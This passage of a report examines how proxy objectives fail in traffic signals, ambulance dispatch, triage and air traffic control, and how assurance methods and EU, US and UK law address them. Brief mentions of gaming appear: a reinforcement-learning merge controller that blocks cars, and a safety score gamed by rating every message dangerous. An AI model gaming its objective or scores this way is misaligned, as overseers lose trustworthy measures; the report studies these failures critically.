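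The analysts could then add a constraint that nobody waits more than 60 seconds. A pedestrian who just misses the seven seconds for stepping off waits for the rest of the cycle, so the cycle can last at most 67 seconds. Compared with the 120-second plan, a 67-second cycle cuts the average pedestrian's wait from 53 seconds to 27 and delays the average driver by about two more seconds.

A stricter limit can leave the main road with too little green time. Capping the wait at 30 seconds would force a 37-second cycle. The side road's green takes 30 of those seconds, leaving the main road 7, or 19% of the cycle. The main road needs a third of the cycle to clear its traffic, so its queue would keep growing unless the engineers also shortened the side road's green.

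To test the constraint, engineers would simulate the worst case, in which one pedestrian presses the button just after the time for stepping off ends, while the main road is at its busiest and the side road is empty. The controller passes only if the walk signal appears within 60 seconds in every run. The engineers would also disconnect the button, after which the controller should show a walk signal in every cycle. On the street, they would count people crossing on red before and after the change, because a short wait is a proxy for people staying on the kerb.

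The analysts found this omission with STPA because they had listed pedestrian injuries as a loss and knew that people cross on red. STPA does not estimate how many injuries the constraint would prevent.

### From hazard to training data with AMLAS

Suppose the junction uses a camera and a trained model to detect waiting pedestrians. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021, can connect such a model to the hazard. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers record an argument and the evidence for it.

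The system must keep every wait below 60 seconds, so the model might have to detect 99% of waiting pedestrians within two seconds. The developers would have to justify the 99% figure and show that the data include children, wheelchair users and people in the dark. Suppose 1,000 test pedestrians include 20 wheelchair users, and the model misses 10 of them but detects everyone else. It meets the 99% requirement overall while missing half the wheelchair users, so the requirement has to apply to each group separately.

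AMLAS might also have exposed the flaw in the pneumonia model that ranked asthma patients as being at lower risk. At the requirements stage, developers would have had to explain why predicting recorded deaths protects patients from being wrongly sent home. A doctor who knew that asthma patients usually went to intensive care could have objected. But AMLAS starts from the system's hazards and safety requirements, so if the hazard analysis omitted a group of people, developers could trace every requirement faithfully and still omit that group.

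### Standards in aviation

When a European air traffic service provider changes its equipment or procedures, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires it to identify hazards, set safety criteria, show that the change meets them and plan how to monitor it. The criteria can be a numerical level of risk or another measure related to risk. The official guidance calls these other measures proxies, and under it the provider should justify its choice of proxy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists this regulation among the rules that its work on AI affects.

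This assessment begins when someone proposes a change, so gradual shifts may never prompt an assessment. At Washington National, for example, traffic grew and airlines brought in larger aircraft over several years.

A separate standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft. A joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026.

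The standard's first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It will also exclude functions whose failure could have effects worse than "major", a category two levels below catastrophic. Reinforcement learning, which led the simulated merge controller to block cars, will not be covered until a later issue. A report on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

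The committee's slides state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is adequate only if the label measures the right thing. A model that accurately predicts the cost of care performs well by this definition, even though it gives sicker Black patients the same score as healthier white patients. The standard still keeps the ordinary hazard assessment of the whole system, and a team would have to catch such a mistake there.

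EASA's AI rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft update to its technical guidance, extending it to reinforcement learning and systems that may run without a person present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

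In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests questions to put to developers, including which decisions the system may influence, what people should not use it for, and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. None directly addresses which quantity the system maximises or what that quantity omits. A regulator could add both questions without waiting for a new standard.

### Standards in medicine and on roads

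Makers of medical devices, including software, generally follow ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019. They define the intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks and keep collecting information after the product is on sale. A 2023 companion guide, BS/AAMI 34971, applies this to machine learning. A misleading result counts as a hazard even if the software has no fault, so the process can cover harm caused by a poor proxy. In allocation, though, the harm may fall on a patient whom the software ranked too low for anyone to examine, and analysing each result on its own can miss that patient.

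The English health service has two further standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a safety case. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England had begun to review them by 2025.

A separate standard for users matters because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. A prediction of hospital admission may be good enough for planning beds but not for deciding who sees a doctor first. A similar log for Seattle's nurse-line prompts would probably have listed callers diverted by mistake, and the fire department would have had to explain how it would detect those mistakes.

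On roads, the closest practice is the *road safety audit*. A team independent of the designers examines a scheme during design, after construction and once it has about a year of crash data. GG 119, a 2020 standard, governs audits on Britain's motorways and trunk roads. The auditors consider all road users' safety, including that of pedestrians and cyclists, and do not trade it against delay, so they are well placed to notice a long wait at the kerb. But GG 119 requires an audit when a scheme physically changes the road. A city that gave its existing traffic lights a new objective would make no physical change, so under a similar rule it might never need an audit.

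### Writing down the objective

These practices rarely call for a record of what a system optimises, so a separate document could help. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that developers would keep revising after a system is in use. A *Reward Report* records what the system optimises, why the designers chose it, what they expect to happen and what evidence would show that they were wrong. The paper's examples include traffic control with Flow, the tool that Pan and colleagues used for the merge experiment.

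In the first entry for the junction, the engineers might write that the controller minimises vehicle delay and that they expect no pedestrian to wait longer than a minute. A recorded wait of 113 seconds would then contradict that assumption, and the engineers would have to explain in the next entry what they did about it.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that documents describing a model at one moment are not enough, because a system's effects change as people respond to it. They cite Los Gatos in California, where a recommended shortcut was fast until so many drivers took it that they congested suburban streets. They propose Reward Reports, which developers can also keep for systems that don't use reinforcement learning. This remains a proposal, with worked examples but no comparison of harm with and without the reports. The reports would do little if nobody outside the development team read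 them.

### Air traffic agents in the trainees' exam

Expert examiners can catch problems that a numerical score misses. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two experimental agents the simulator exercises that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, uses to examine trainees. One agent, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient routes that meet its safety requirements and bring each aircraft out of the airspace at the agreed height.

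Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises. Instructors watched and wrote reports, which an assessor used to decide the final grades. The developers then revised Hawk, and it took the exam again seven months later.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
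| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The assessors failed both agents on safety although neither broke the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. NATS teaches trainees to *ensure* separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or the controller says nothing more. For example, a trainee might hold a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below another until their paths have crossed. An agent that lets it climb because the two should pass six miles apart may keep them separated but has not ensured it. The comments on Hawk list six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

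Both agents would have received full marks on a score that counted only losses of separation. Falcon's one pass was in coordination, where its designers had made the agreed exit height a constraint, and Falcon met it every time.

At least seven of the instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs by trainees and agents. Their grades were reasonably consistent but far from perfectly so, with an agreement of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They graded agents about as consistently as trainees. The exam covers fictional airspace and leaves out radio communication, so a pass would not show that an agent was ready for real traffic.

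Carvell and colleagues plan to turn the instructors' feedback into numerical objectives and reward functions, then have experts examine how agents behave under them. These rewards will be proxies for the instructors' judgement, so the expert review will still matter after the agents' scores start to rise.

### Scoring language models by consequence

Language models could help controllers by extracting instructions from radio calls. They are usually scored with F1, which generally gives a wrong altitude no more weight than a wrong radio frequency. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each item by its importance, using ratings from 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India. Its score is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the item scores together so that several easy successes cannot make up for one dangerous mistake.

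An instruction might tell an aircraft to climb to 35,000 feet after passing a certain point. The callsign and altitude each have a weight of 1, and the condition "after passing" has a weight of 0.5. A correct item counts as 1 and a missed one as 0.00001. The altitude has 40% of the total weight, so missing only the altitude gives a score of 0.00001 to the power 0.4, or 0.01.

| Mistake | Share of items correct | Weighted average | Geometric score |
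|---|---|---|---|
| Condition missing | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Altitude wrong | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

On 500 real radio calls, GPT-5.4 was the best of eight models without extra help, with an F1 of 0.74 and a geometric score of 0.54. The gap between the scores proves little by itself, because the geometric score is harsher by design. The change in the models' ranking is more revealing. GPT-5.1 beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on F1, 0.72 to 0.67, but lost on the geometric score, 0.45 to 0.49, so a buyer choosing between them on F1 would have picked the model more likely to lose critical information. The geometric score also correlated more strongly with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs, at 0.68 versus 0.44 for F1.

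Changing the training objective also helped. When Chang and colleagues trained a small model with greater penalties for errors on critical items, it extracted 58% of instructions completely, compared with 40% after ordinary training. Its F1 also rose from 0.70 to 0.77, so the gain didn't come only from training and testing on the same weights.

The weights are still judgements. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, gave conditions a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.5, after asking five controllers about movements on the ground. It also tested performance on speech transcribed by software. GPT-4o-mini's consequence-weighted score fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to 0.07 with one speech recogniser, a drop that a test on written text alone would not reveal.

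A safety score can also be gamed. In another test, models rated the danger of errors pilots made when repeating instructions back. GPT-4o-mini underestimated the danger in 46% of cases, compared with only 3% for a version of Llama. However, Llama identified the right level of danger in just 24% of cases. A model that rated every message extremely dangerous would never underestimate the danger, but it would be useless. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but they will need the same checks.

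### Evidence that assurance prevents proxy failures

There is good evidence that assurance can find bad objectives, but very little that this reduces deaths or injuries. ACAS X's developers found and corrected excessive reversals before any airliner carried the system, the pneumonia team rejected its neural network, and NATS's assessors failed two agents that had kept every aircraft apart. In each case, experts looked at individual decisions instead of the total score.

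The evidence for STPA is similar. Leveson has described a blind comparison for the American electricity industry in which analysts applied several methods to a nuclear plant's design. Only STPA identified an accident that had happened there. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison reported by the method's developer.

Safety cases can also miss fatal hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The fault was in the aircraft's design, not in an objective, but a team that assumes its software is safe has just as little reason to ask what the software leaves out.

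A controlled comparison would be hard to run because organisations apply the most assurance to their most dangerous systems and because prevented accidents leave no record. Organisations could still publish each case where a hazard analysis led them to change an objective. Replaying the same calls or flights under the old objective would then give an estimate of the harm avoided by the change.

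## Legal requirements on allocation systems

Safety assurance works only if an organisation is willing to question its own objective, and the law can require some of that questioning. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed attempt to do so. It applies most of its safety duties to *high-risk* systems and divides them between the *provider*, usually the company that makes the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

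The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as software that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. It doesn't cover programs that simply follow rules people have written, such as always sending the closest idle ambulance. European Commission guidance from 2025 also excludes some conventional optimisation methods. The Act could therefore apply to a trained model but not to a simple program with the same bad objective.

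### High-risk systems and their dates

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists particular uses, including road traffic management and ambulance dispatch. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

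*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

| System | Route | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI that adjusts traffic lights for an operator the state has designated as critical | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that classifies emergency calls or dispatches ambulances | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
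| AI that triages emergency patients but is not a medical device | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI triage that is a medical device needing independent assessment | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component of an aircraft | Annex I, through aviation law | Set by aviation law |

A provider that lawfully sold the first unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. A company may therefore take on the full duties by replacing a bad objective with a better one, while a competitor that keeps its bad objective remains exempt. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

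### Traffic lights

For road traffic, Annex III covers only *safety components*. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Adaptive signals are hard to classify under this definition because cities buy them mainly to cut delay. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the new definition, treat AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. They exclude a platform that analyses traffic flow but does not directly change anything. Google's Green Light, whose recommendations city engineers accept or reject, might therefore be exempt from the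 duties. This is uncertain because the Commission also says human involvement alone does not change a system's class.

The Commission's draft would apply the high-risk class only where a member state has designated the road authority or operator as critical, so the same controller could be high-risk in a capital city but not in a small town. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup protects people, and vendors could cite the signal-timing limits in the roadside cabinet as such a backup.

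A definition based on failure can exclude a controller that works as designed but keeps pedestrians waiting too long. However, once a controller is classed as high-risk, its provider must also address the risks of normal use.

### Emergency calls, triage and disasters

Annex III covers any AI intended to evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, set their priority or triage emergency patients, whether or not it is a safety component. The European Commission includes software that analyses the audio of a call to help the call-taker judge its severity, even if the call-taker makes the decision. Seattle's nurse-line prompts would probably fit that description, but software that only transcribes calls would not.

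Triage software that counts as a medical device generally follows the Annex I route. It therefore has eight months longer to comply than software that sorts patients without any clinical assessment, although it must already meet medical-device law.

A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The Commission gives the example of a display that shows commanders each casualty's location and body temperature but does not rank the casualties. The provider itself judges whether the system qualifies, but must document that judgement and register the system.

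Under the EU AI Act, the risk class of disaster-response software depends on how closely it is tied to dispatch. A tool that recommends where to send crews is high-risk, while one that scans social media for new topics is not. If an agency bought the scanning tool and started using its map of posts to rank districts for dispatch, Article 25 would make the agency the tool's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

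### Why aviation has separate rules

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers road traffic but not air traffic, and Annex I lists civil aviation in a section to which very little of the Act applies directly. The Act instead amends the EU's main aviation regulation to make the Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules. The EU chose this approach to avoid interfering with aviation's existing regulators and approval procedures. The amendment has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

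The requirements on airlines and air traffic control companies therefore depend on EASA's unfinished AI rules rather than on the 2027 and 2028 dates. Those rules might not cover an objective that people pursue without AI, such as a fuel league table or an airport's arrival rate. Ordinary aviation law, including fuel reserve rules, still limits how far people can pursue such objectives.

### Must a provider justify its proxy?

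The most direct provision is in Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which requires a provider's technical documentation to state "what the system is designed to optimise for", give the rationale for its key design choices and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. Under this provision, the manufacturer of the American software that ranked patients by predicted cost would have had to record that the software predicted cost, and why. Authorities can demand this documentation, but the Act does not require the provider to publish it.

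Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, shows what the main articles add to this record. Article 10 requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". The American software assumed that patients who cost more are sicker, and a reviewer can compare that assumption with medical records once it is written down. Providers must also look for biases and gaps in the data. For systems that involve no training, such as an optimiser with hand-chosen weights, Article 10 covers only the test data.

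Article 9 gives the strongest grounds for challenging a proxy. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health and safety when people use the system as intended, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. A dispatch program that runs without error but leaves cardiac arrest patients waiting would fall within this duty.

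Article 15 is less helpful. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and a declaration of the accuracy metrics, but a model can accurately predict the wrong label, as the pneumonia model did. For systems that keep learning in use, providers must also reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later input data.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, staff must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also design the system to account for *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. These measures don't help much if the software ranks a patient so low that nobody looks at the case.

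These provisions require a provider to give reasons for its choices and deal with foreseeable harm, as well as keep a record. But none of them expressly requires evidence that improving the proxy improves the true objective, or a comparison with a different objective. A provider might satisfy them by arguing that faster responses generally help patients, as British governments did to defend the eight-minute target.

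The quality of the reasons therefore depends on who checks them. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor. Providers of other systems assess their own, so an authority may not read the reasons until something has gone wrong.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them and within ten if someone has died. It covers deaths to which a system contributed indirectly, so a fatal delay could count. But someone first has to suspect a link between the system and the death, which is unlikely where nobody tracks waiting times.

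### An invented dispatch product

Suppose a company sells software to a public ambulance service. The software estimates each caller's urgency and recommends which ambulance to send, and it maximises the share of calls reached within eight minutes. It is not a medical device, and the company first sells it in 2028, so the Annex III duties apply from the start.

The company replays 1,000 past calls, 30 of them cardiac arrests:

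| | Existing dispatch | New software |
|---|---|---|
| All calls reached within eight minutes | 750 (75%) | 780 (78%) |
| Cardiac arrests reached within eight minutes | 24 (80%) | 18 (60%) |

The 78% is a suitable test result if the company writes the intended purpose as "increase the share of calls reached in eight minutes", but not if it writes "help the patients in greatest danger". Even with the first wording, the company must address foreseeable risks to health, and longer waits for patients in cardiac arrest are plainly foreseeable. It would have to change the objective, add a constraint or defend the remaining risk as acceptable.

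The main duties of the company and the ambulance service are:

| Task | Company | Ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce risks, then test the software | Assess the effects on callers' fundamental rights before first use |
| Data | State what the data measure and check for bias and gaps | Make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Documents | Record the objective and the reasons for it, keep the file for ten years and supply instructions | Follow the instructions and keep logs for at least six months |
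| Human control | Let dispatchers understand, override and stop the software | Assign trained staff with enough authority and support |
| Approval | Run a quality management system, assess compliance, apply the CE mark and register the product | Check that the product is in the EU database and register its use |
| Operation | Monitor results, correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor the software, report incidents, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and tell staff and callers about it |

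The ambulance service can find out what happened to patients more easily than the company can. But the Act requires the service to monitor the software "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions mention only the eight-minute figure, the service could follow them without ever comparing patient survival. A careful buyer would make sure the contract covers patient outcomes for each type of emergency.

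The service can also change the time limit or the weights as an ordinary setting if the company planned and assessed that option. If the service makes a substantial change that the company did not plan, it could become the provider and have to assess the altered product itself.

A caller who waited too long could complain to the market surveillance authority and, in some cases, ask the service to explain the software's role in the decision. Callers can use these rights only if they know or suspect that the software affected their wait. Most breaches of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

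### Too vague or too heavy?

Critics can call the duties vague because they rely on words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "reasonably foreseeable". The company with the dispatch software cannot look up how many delayed responses to cardiac arrests are acceptable in exchange for reaching 30 more calls on time. Technical standards were supposed to provide such details, but they are late. The Commission's draft guidance is also unclear in places. It refers to software that would "dispatch" emergency triage systems, although people dispatch ambulances and use triage systems to sort patients.

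The argument for general wording is that the Act has to cover traffic lights, emergency calls and hospital triage. A precise number in law can also become another bad target. If the Act had required ambulances to reach 75% of calls within eight minutes, the invented product would have passed easily. A more useful precise rule would require every provider to name the outcome it cares about and report how that outcome changes when the proxy improves.

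Other critics think the duties are too heavy. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Union conceded in the Digital Omnibus that the burden was heavier than expected, but it attributed this to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and did not conclude that the safety duties were wrong. Small and medium-sized companies can supply simplified documentation.

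Both criticisms can be right. The dispatch company has to maintain logs, declarations, registrations and a quality system, yet its file may devote only a paragraph to the question that matters most for a patient in cardiac arrest. Cutting paperwork would reduce the company's burden but wouldn't improve that paragraph.

### The United States

American law has no equivalent of the AI Act and divides these systems among several regulators. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. In its guidance, the FDA says that a clinician making a time-critical decision may not have time for that review, so it generally still treats software for such decisions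 as a device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed other parts of the guidance, including those on some software that gives a single recommendation, but kept this approach to time-critical decisions.

The exemption depends on whether a clinician can check the software, not on what it optimises. Device makers must still show that their products are safe and effective for the stated use, which can bring the objective under review. For instance, the FDA's rule for software that prioritises medical scans requires an appropriate measure of clinical effectiveness. The rule's example of effective triage is faster review of prioritised images, which is itself a proxy for better health.

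No general federal rule governs the objective of ambulance-dispatch software, and software that only assigns vehicles is probably not a medical device. The Federal Communications Commission regulates how telephone networks deliver 911 calls, while states and local governments oversee most of what happens after that. In Seattle, the main controls were the city's surveillance ordinance and its ambulance contract.

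Civil-rights law covers part of the gap. A 2024 federal rule required health organisations that receive federal money to look for decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost-prediction software did not use race as an input, so such a search could have missed it, but the rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

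Aviation has the broadest duty. The FAA requires airlines to run a *safety management system*, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to charter operators and some aircraft manufacturers. Before introducing or changing a system, the company must analyse the system's function and purpose, identify hazards and control the risks. It must then monitor whether the controls work. An airline that gave its fuel-planning software a new target would have to take these steps whether or not the software used AI.

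This duty does not guarantee a good objective either, because the airline decides which risks are acceptable. The rule for airlines also does not bind the FAA's controllers, who work under a separate internal system. The FAA itself set the arrival rate at Washington National.

### Britain

Britain also has no general AI act, but some of its older duties bear more directly on the choice of objective. Public bodies must consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes, ages and disabilities. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased. An ambulance service that bought speech-recognition software would have a similar reason to test it on different accents before relying on the maker's assurances.

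Patients can also sue for negligence. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that the London Ambulance Service owed a patient a duty of care after accepting a call, and was liable for an ambulance that arrived unreasonably late. But the court stressed that an ambulance had been available and that there was no conflict of priorities. It suggested that courts might not be suited to hearing challenges to how a service allocates scarce resources. A patient could therefore face a harder case if the software's objective sent the ambulance to someone less urgent.

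English traffic law comes closest to stating an objective. The Traffic Management Act 2004 requires local authorities to keep traffic moving as efficiently as is reasonably practicable, alongside their other duties and policies, and it counts pedestrians as traffic. A council that set its signals to minimise only vehicle delay would be using a narrower objective than the Act's. However, the Act does not limit how long pedestrians can be made to wait to cross.
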